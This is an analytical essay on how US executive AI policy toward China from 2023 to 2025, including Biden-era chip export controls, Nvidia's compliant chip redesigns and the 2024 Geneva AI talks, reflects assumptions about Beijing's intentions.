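# Assumptions about Chinese intentions in US executive AI strategy, 2023–2025

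## What it means for a policy to assume something about China's intentions

US executive AI strategy towards China consists of the trade rules, diplomatic contacts, presidential orders and strategy papers through which the president and federal departments deal with China as a rival in artificial intelligence (AI). This strategy changed direction between 2023 and 2025. President Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and opened talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called open lines of communication on AI risk an important part of "responsibly managing competition". President Donald Trump's administration published its own strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The White House's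 *AI Action Plan* page opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

Xi Jinping led China on both dates, so a change of leadership in Beijing does not explain the difference. American politics explains some of it, and the progress of AI in between may explain some too. Another part may be what officials in Washington believed China's government wanted, and whether they thought talks could help. The second approach also changed over time. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was promoting a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI, with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

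### Intentions, capabilities and the choice of chips

A government's intentions are what it means to do, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it is able to do. Outsiders can examine evidence of capabilities, but they cannot test intentions in the same way. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, could describe R1 as a high performer at a fraction of the cost of comparable American products. Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) treats intentions as an adversary's foreign policy plans with regard to the status quo, and distinguishes three types of adversary. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like the balance of power to shift in its favor and may have plans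 ready, but holds back when the likely losses look high. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position.

Scholars disagree about how much outsiders can learn about a state's intentions. Sebastian Rosato argues in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that only a handful of people know a great power's plans, that they have reasons to conceal them, and that even a correct reading becomes outdated when leaders or circumstances change. On this view, governments therefore respond to each other's strength, and each one's precautions alarm the other, a pattern that scholars call a security dilemma. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015) on whether great powers can discern intentions.

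If Rosato is right, no confident view of Beijing's aims is a sound basis for policy. That seems too strong, because some acts require such a sacrifice from a government, or limit its later choices so much, that one with hostile plans would hesitate to perform them as a bluff. Many theorists give such acts more weight than words, but leaders may not. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union. The record best fit her thesis that leaders attend selectively, relying on their own expectations and vivid personal impressions and sometimes ignoring such acts. On that account, a hawkish official may take even a major concession for a trick, so Washington's beliefs about China's intentions are weak evidence of what those intentions are.

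American officials used chip rules to act without settling what China intended. AI models need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips draw a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, officials can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate several steps of production. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS that treats the chip rules as being about advanced AI more than about semiconductors.

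Export controls turn these properties into leverage by requiring a government licence, often refused, to sell listed goods abroad. The Commerce Department announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 (WITA, *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, 2024). McGuire, a former official who helped develop such rules, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that export controls are among the most powerful tools Washington has in its technological competition with China. They are attractive because refusing a licence can reduce what China can do whether or not Washington understands China's intentions.

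### Four questions about Beijing

A belief about China's intentions in AI is usually an answer to one of four questions:

1. What does China's government want from AI?
2. Is that aim fixed, or does it respond to American conduct?
3. Would China's government keep an agreement?
4. What would it do with a lead?

The answers to these questions can vary independently. A government might want first place in AI and still keep an agreement, provided each party could verify the other's compliance well enough to catch cheating easily. Its aims might be modest but grow because it sees American controls as an attempt to hold it down, in which case pressure helps create the adversary the controls were meant to contain. If its aims are fixed, pressure does not have this effect. The fourth question matters most to arguments about a race, because the danger of finishing second depends on what the winner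 does next. If China used its lead to sell cheap models abroad, it would hurt American firms, whereas using it to disable American defences would threaten national security.

### How to read a belief from a policy

When officials put the belief into words, it is a stated assumption. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the chip controls in part to American concern about military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve its armed forces. Officials with this concern assume that Beijing wants AI at least partly for its military, which answers part of the first question.

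An implied assumption is a belief without which the policy would make no sense, whether or not anyone voices it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) looks for such assumptions in the argument that a country must drop AI safety rules to win the race. For that argument to work, a lead would have to last, regulation would have to slow innovation badly, and speed would have to add more security than it takes away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similar assumptions in the chip controls. They presuppose that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent power through the cloud, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The same method works for beliefs about Beijing, but most policies are compatible with several beliefs, so it is fair to attribute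 to policymakers only the weakest one that would make sense of the policy.

Conduct is a third kind of evidence, especially when two aims conflict. Before the Geneva talks, American officials stressed that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, Reuters). Those officials evidently valued the chip controls above anything they expected China to offer in exchange. The Trump administration made different choices in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce reportedly withheld new controls during tariff talks, and in July it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In December the administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, and a Congressional Research Service legal note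 (2026) later examined the licence fees involved.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) infers from such loosening that the US government has not consistently raced. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, suggests instead that Beijing's controls on rare earths had frightened Washington into a détente. If so, the chip sales are weak evidence of what the administration believed about China's intentions, since even an official convinced that China seeks dominance could trade chips for rare-earth magnets the US needed.

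### Where the method can mislead

A published rule seldom expresses one person's view. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at Commerce, recalls that the White House pushed to restrict more items while Commerce wanted a more tailored approach. His superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, gave two rather different accounts of the controls' purpose. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) quotes her saying in a December 2023 interview that the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Industry confusion about the goal then peaked. Towards the end of Biden's term, Raimondo told *The Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and described the controls as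 speed bumps.

Officials also write for several audiences. When Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* identified four likely ones: federal agencies, American AI companies, allies, and rivals such as China and Russia. The memorandum never names China, although most of it is about outcompeting China. CSIS adds that the written case for the 2022 chip controls focused on China's military and weapons of mass destruction. Some allies found that case incomplete, and the administration had mostly not stated the larger reason in public, which was the strategic importance of frontier AI. Congress also reads these documents and can write export rules into law.

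Talks with China can also be meant to influence other countries. Before the Geneva meeting, an American official argued that Washington would gain credibility with much of the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. Washington could therefore hold the meeting without trusting Beijing. Abiri finds that governments and companies also use race language to argue against regulation, so an official who spoke of a race in 2025 may have had American regulators in mind as much as Chinese laboratories.

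Some controls can be justified with almost no assumption about China's intentions. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Action Plan by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the plan's case for denying compute to "foreign adversaries". The plan's reason is that compute enables economic dynamism and new military capabilities. Apart from the word "adversaries", the passage contains no claim about anyone's intentions. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* moves the argument further from China by making the case for strict controls depend on how soon AI will surpass human ability.

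### One ban, three beliefs

Suppose the Commerce Department refuses to let an American firm sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese cloud company. One official supports the refusal because she thinks Beijing is expansionist and would use the chip in a military build-up. Her colleague thinks the buyer wants it for ordinary business, but he supports the refusal because he doubts anyone could tell where the chip would end up. Experts cited in the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* similarly say that China's approach blurs the line between commercial and military users. The officials' superior believes China is content with its position today, but backs the refusal because intentions can change faster than a country loses computing power.

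All three officials would sign the same ban, but they would disagree about when to lift it. The official who fears expansion would want proof that Beijing's aims had changed. Her colleague, who worries about diversion, would accept reliable checks on buyers. Their superior would consider relative strength, for instance whether China could by then make an equal chip itself. The terms of a sale can therefore reveal more about what officials believe than a ban does. Brookings reports that the Trump administration's later terms for selling more capable chips capped exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers and required know-your-customer checks to prevent military use. Those terms fit worries about diversion and relative strength, but they would be an odd choice for anyone convinced that any such chip would serve a Chinese bid for military dominance.

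### Who makes the policy, and when

The president sets the direction by executive order, and White House staff draft the strategies. The National Security Council (NSC), part of the White House, coordinates the departments on security matters. The State Department is responsible for diplomacy with China and with allies. Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center of the State Department led the delegation to Geneva together. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It is also responsible for promoting economic growth, which may explain why it prefers narrower rules.

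The Treasury issued the rule implementing Biden's limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI, and under Bessent it has become a leading voice on China. Asia Times quotes Bessent as saying, "We are going to be rivals, but we want the rivalry to be fair." The Commerce Department still approves chip sales, as Bessent said when CNBC asked him about the H200 in May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that there would be AI talks with China if China were leading.

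| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Commerce restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | WITA |
| August 2023 | Biden orders limits on US investment in Chinese chips and some AI | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Commerce extends the controls to chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits | Congressional Research Service |
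| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside near San Francisco, agree that experts should discuss AI risk | White House |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva | White House |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI | CSIS |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | White House |
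| December 2024 | Commerce adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to the controls | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | United States Studies Centre |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | White House |
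| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warns a Paris summit against excessive AI regulation | Abiri |
| April 2025 | Nvidia discloses that it needs a licence to sell China its H20 chip | Congressional Research Service |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | CNAS |
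| August 2025 | Commerce approves H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | Asia Times |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Congressional Research Service |

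## The Biden export controls and the threat they assumed

The Biden administration's chip rules followed from a decision about how far ahead of China the United States should be. Officials had long thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale" approach. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the Commerce Department announced its first broad controls, Sullivan dropped that standard for the most important technologies, including advanced chips. He said the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

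Under a sliding-scale standard, Washington relaxes its export limits as American firms release better chips, so Chinese buyers stay roughly the same distance behind. Under a fixed standard, the gap grows every year as American chips improve. When Commerce set its processing limit in October 2022, Nvidia's H100 was already reaching customers and scored more than three times that limit.

Sullivan justified the controls by describing computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for the rest of the technology sector, and said that advances in computing were also driving military modernisation. He said the United States faced a competitor in China that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit to do it. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that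 export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as keep technology out of its hands.

Commerce later confirmed the link between this speech and its rules. When a commenter cited the speech as evidence of a major shift in policy, officials replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's second major chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that Sullivan had been previewing policy and that the October 2022 controls were consistent with it.

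### Small yard, high fence

By the following spring Beijing was calling the controls a "technology blockade". Sullivan rejected the phrase in a speech at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023). He described a policy of protecting foundational technologies "with a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies. He said the restrictions covered only "a narrow slice of technology", would stay focused on technology that could tilt the military balance, and were aimed at a few countries that meant to challenge the United States militarily. He also pointed out that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before.

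The two speeches are compatible, since an administration can want the largest possible lead in a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. But advanced chips are useful in many industries. If they multiply the force of the whole technology sector, as Sullivan had argued in 2022, then restricting them also affects a great deal beyond those few technologies.

The Brookings speech also takes a view on whether China's aims respond to American conduct. Sullivan said earlier administrations had assumed that economic integration would make countries more responsible and open, but that it had not stopped China from expanding its military ambitions in its region. This is a fair account of what happened, but it cannot show how China would have behaved without the trade. Sullivan did not claim that Beijing's aims were fixed. He wanted to work with China on climate, health and food security,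 and said that managing competition "ultimately takes two willing parties".

### The reasons Commerce gave

The rules describe the threat in more detail than the speeches do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and refine calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It adds that China was using AI tools to track its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It describes the controls as a response to China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the technology in these ways, which is a stated assumption about intentions as well as capabilities.

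The most specific evidence in the 2022 text concerns supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors and boards to build two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believed were used for "nuclear explosive activities". In 2015 Commerce had put the university on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In April 2021 it listed seven more Chinese entities, including the chip designer Phytium, for supporting the armed forces or weapons programmes. These cases are good evidence that some Chinese institutions used American computing for military purposes.

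They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do with a stronger military. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The same passage described a missile force that was becoming more survivable, with the aim of ensuring "an intercontinental second-strike capability", which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Both an expansionist state and one that only feared for its own deterrent would want that capability.

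By October 2023 the emphasis had moved from supercomputers to frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China wanted advanced chips to build AI models that would serve its "goal of surpassing" the United States and its allies in military power. Officials' listed concerns included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. This was mostly a forecast, since the rule refers to the models' "potential" for advanced warfare, whereas the TianHe case concerned machines that already existed.

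US officials extended these military fears to sales that looked civilian because of military-civil fusion, China's effort to remove barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Older export rules generally applied when a seller knew that a product was going to a forbidden use. Officials argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion weakened those rules by making such uses harder to recognise. They therefore began to require licences for some activities even when an American could not determine the precise end use. A year later they repeated that military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify purely civilian transactions.

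### October 2022: processing power and connections

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another, and a slow connection leaves fast processors idle.

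Commerce would refuse most applications under a "presumption of denial". It also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems that could perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. It used a foreign direct product rule to cover products made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan relied on certain American technology or software to make a listed chip, sending the chip to China required an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new chip and computer requirements to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

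The rule also aimed to keep China from making such chips at home. Clarke reported in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* that it covered equipment for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below. It set similar limits for memory chips. Americans now needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories even when no American product was involved. One commenter said that engineers might give up their citizenship to keep such jobs. Officials replied in 2023 that they "highly" discouraged this and warned that anyone who did it should not count on being able to return.

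Nvidia soon found a way to keep selling that complied with the rule but left much of its purpose unmet. Its A100 chip met both tests, so Nvidia produced the A800, which Clarke described as essentially an A100 with less chip-to-chip bandwidth. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. According to a client memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia and other companies cut the connection speed of their China-only chips without changing peak processing performance.

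### October 2023: the A800 and H800

Commerce concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It announced new rules on 17 October 2023. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rules covered the A800 and H800, as well as the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming chip. The main change was to drop the connection test. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its products for China around this parameter.

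In its place the 2023 rule had a measure called total processing performance:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

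According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its MacTOPS is half of 312, or 156, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. This is above the limit of 4,800, so the chip needs a licence. The product guide also lists 624 trillion operations, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in suitable data, but the rule excludes that method of counting. Nvidia's data sheet gives the A100 the same 312 trillion operations, so the two chips have the same score. The law had distinguished them only by link speed, which was 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 400 on the A800.

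A second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Datacentre chips that score at least 1,600 need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more. Officials added this test because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A800 has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496 but had the same density, so it would still have needed a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* credited the density test with stopping the two chips, but their total scores alone were high enough to require a licence.

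The rules also set a lower band for somewhat weaker datacentre chips and powerful gaming chips. Exporters could send these to China after notifying Commerce and waiting out a 25-day review, but not to military users. A datacentre chip fell into this band if it scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed its next chips for China to fall just below these thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the H20 with a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, the L20 with a density of 3.13, and the L2 with a score of 1,544.

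| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips | Density | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | about 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | about 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Officials had read credible reports of Chinese firms buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using datacentres outside China. They extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. In CSET's example, Commerce would probably refuse to license the sale of an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of China's Alibaba, but approve the same sale to a Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips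 from American cloud providers, a gap that CSET expected Commerce to address later.

### From memory chips to a worldwide system

Washington had now restricted processing power twice, but a chip's usefulness for AI also depends on how fast it can move data from memory, as the H20 showed. A model's parameters have to travel from memory to the processor, and when the model is answering users, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 had less than half the A100's processing score, yet it could move 4.0 terabytes a second from memory, about twice as much as the A100. It did this with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor.

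On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. The rule again used a density threshold, requiring a licence for any stack that could move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit. Much of the supply came from South Korea, and the rule covered it through the foreign direct product method. The rule closed a gap in the controls on China's own chip production, since a Chinese firm that could design and make an AI processor still needed memory for it. It did not cover finished processors with the memory already attached, such as the H20.

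Commerce added 140 firms to the Entity List on the same day, mostly Chinese chip factories, toolmakers and companies that invested in them. It also restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment. The department said the package was meant to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. The second goal goes well beyond keeping particular products from the military.

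The last and widest of the rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office and less than three months after his National Security Memorandum on AI. It required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere in the world and divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could obtain chips with few limits.
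- China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained under a presumption of denial.
- Most other countries, among them India, Saudi Arabia and Poland, could buy up to a national ceiling, and more through companies that met American security standards.

The standard ceiling for a country in the last group was a total processing performance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 each. Small orders did not count towards it.

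The framework also applied export controls to AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the work. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Without this control, a company might have obeyed every chip rule and still trained a model abroad whose weights ended up in China. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published, because controlling them would have achieved little. It never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced its repeal two days before most of the requirements were due to begin.

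### What the rules assumed about China

Taken together, the rules imply that Washington could not reliably tell China's civilian buyers from its military ones. Commerce made the milder claim that military-civil fusion had made this harder. But a presumption of denial makes sense only if mistakes would be too frequent or too serious to risk approving sales one at a time. Officials evidently thought the distinction could work for less powerful chips, since the lower band of the 2023 rule shows they were willing to let gaming chips go to Chinese civilians while barring military users. It would therefore be unfair to say they believed every Chinese company works for the army.

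Critics also questioned how much China's military needed the restricted chips. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that China's military systems relied mainly on older chips made at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced weapons and for the supercomputers that help design them. The claim about supercomputers has better support, since the TianHe machines were built for the kind of calculation used in weapons design. Officials gave no figures to support their claim about chips inside the weapons.

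Another implied assumption is that Chinese assurances about end use are worth little. A Chinese cloud company could promise not to serve the military, but under a presumption of denial the promise would rarely change the outcome. The 2022 rule, however, provided for case-by-case review of equipment sales to chip factories in China if the owner was headquartered in the United States or a friendly country, taking into account the factory's customers and compliance plans. Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories were both in China, so the difference was whose assurances Commerce would consider. The Diffusion Framework similarly allowed companies in many countries to earn larger allocations through security checks, but closed this route to Chinese firms.

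Officials had some grounds for this distrust. They cited a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military programmes, as well as the purchases through subsidiaries. But these cases involved companies and research institutes that wanted chips. They are evidence that private assurances can fail, and much weaker evidence that China's government would break an agreement it had negotiated for its own benefit, especially one that let each side check on the other.

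The policy rested mainly on the assumption that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, whatever Beijing said at the time about its plans. The United States would not need "as large of a lead as possible" over a country whose success would be harmless. Officials could have supported the policy without believing that China was planning aggression. But when Commerce wrote in the rules of "demonstrated intent" and a goal of surpassing American military power, it treated hostile aims as established, though uncertainty about them would have been enough to justify the controls.

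In practice, that stronger claim meant that the 2022 and 2023 rules did not list anything China's government could do to have the controls lifted. A policy based on uncertainty can specify what would reduce that uncertainty, such as datacentre inspections or reliable records of who uses a chip. The rules did promise regular review of the thresholds, and officials revised them in response to new chips and new methods of evasion.

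### Narrow controls or containment

The most common objection was that national security was a pretext for holding China back. Lamb (2022), writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, accused the administration of a "Cold War mentality". Some American observers read the controls similarly but did not object to them. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted damage to three Chinese industries and added that this was "clearly the point".

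Officials consistently denied that the controls had an economic purpose. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in October 2023 that they protected technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications", as Tom's Hardware reported. When commenters warned of harm to trade and of Chinese retaliation, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it agreed on the importance of continued trade with China and had not adopted the controls as "protective trade measures". It added that economic concerns mattered but could not deter it from acting on national security. When another commenter asked for more cooperation to reduce the risk of war, officials answered that the United States was already working with China to reduce tensions where it could.

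Much in the rules supports the officials. Commerce left older kinds of chips alone, exempted consumer products, and accepted complicated technical tests when a ban on all chip sales would have been simpler. A government trying to cripple China's whole economy would have had little reason to do this. Some critics thought the approach too timid. In a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan's speech, Oren Cass, head of the think tank American Compass, argued that only decoupling the two economies would be enough. Sullivan had himself said that trade failed to make China more responsible, so Cass had a point about consistency. But Sullivan's position requires only that most trade does not strengthen China's military, not that trade improves China's behaviour.

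The denial is harder to accept for AI and advanced chips. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home "would be contrary to U.S. national security". On that reasoning, a Chinese advanced chip industry was the threat, whoever its customers were. In 2023 officials said they had chosen "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and could not make themselves. By December 2024, officials had announced that impairing China's advanced chip industry was a goal. The controls covered a narrow range of goods, as Sullivan said, but within that range they amounted to containment. Their economic cost to China was bound to grow as more of its economy came to depend on AI.

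## The Biden dialogue with China: San Francisco, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023, about four weeks after Commerce moved to stop sales of the A800 and H800, Biden met Xi in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. They also agreed to restart military contacts and cooperate against the fentanyl trade.

Each government then published its own summary of the meeting. The American one, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. According to the readout, Biden also defended the technology controls, telling Xi that the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".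 Beijing therefore knew from the start that the talks would not replace the controls.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), presents AI mainly as a field for cooperation. Xi lists it with climate change as an emerging area of common interest, and the account mentions the planned talks without referring to risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

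Xi also assured Biden that China had "no plan to surpass or unseat the United States". Commerce had just asserted the opposite in its October rule, at least about military power. Xi's assurance is poor evidence either way, because a leader who had such a plan would probably say the same. Xi then complained that export controls, investment screening and sanctions were a way of containing China, and asked for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. According to the Chinese account, Biden replied that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress China's development. Biden's assurance was no more persuasive than Xi's, and Xi could cite the chip rules as evidence against it.

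### The road to Geneva

Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first round of talks that spring, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). American officials consulted allies beforehand, hoping to give Beijing a "unified message".

On a call with reporters before the Geneva meeting, officials said they expected each side to explain how it saw the risks of advanced AI, what it was doing about them at home, and what part international governance should play. They spent much of the call on what the meeting would not include. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) quotes them ruling out a joint statement, "particular deliverables", technical collaboration, joint research on frontier AI and any bargaining over technology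 controls. They would not say whether nuclear weapons would come up.

Because the meeting offered so little, the officials justified it by the danger of not talking. One said that intense competition calls for intense diplomacy "to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", particularly over AI. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, an official compares the talks to American efforts to prevent nuclear war with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. This comparison assumes little about China's intentions beyond a wish to avoid disaster. American presidents signed arms agreements with Moscow while preparing to fight it, because both governments wanted to avoid nuclear war.

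The officials also said openly that they saw the talks as part of a contest with China "to shape the rules of the road", while exploring whether every country could accept some of those rules. They planned to use the meeting to object to the way China was deploying AI in its armed forces and security services, which they believed was undermining American and allied security.

### Who came, and what each side reported

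Chhabra and Center brought colleagues from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

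The two lead American officials worked on technology, while Yang handled relations with the United States. Beijing may simply have sent the department that usually deals with Washington, but the choice is also consistent with the Chinese government seeing AI as one more issue in a wider dispute.

Both governments published readouts the next day. The Chinese ministry posted its text on WeChat, and the website Geopolitechs translated it. The table compares that translation with the White House statement.

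| Topic | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other concerns |
| Development | AI should benefit developing and developed countries alike | Each side described how it promotes AI for economic and social development |
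| Global rules | Keep building consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should play the leading role |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" |
| Shared ground | No shared conclusion reported; Washington wants open lines of communication | Both sides recognised opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed |

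Washington objected to how China used AI, while Beijing objected to American efforts to limit China's access to it. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out that the White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Sullivan was more specific that October, when he accused China of using AI to repress people at home, spread misinformation and undermine American and allied security. American officials saw such conduct as a reason for the restrictions, so neither side could concede the other's complaint without weakening its own.

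The Chinese wording was harsher than the usual English quotation suggests. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translates the complaint as "restrictions and repression", and the Chinese term, *daya*, is commonly translated as "suppression".

The disagreement over the United Nations was also about power. Chinese experts prefer the UN because it includes nearly every country and gives developing ones a voice, according to Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino*. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds another motive, to prevent American companies and the US government from decisively influencing the rules. American officials put more effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

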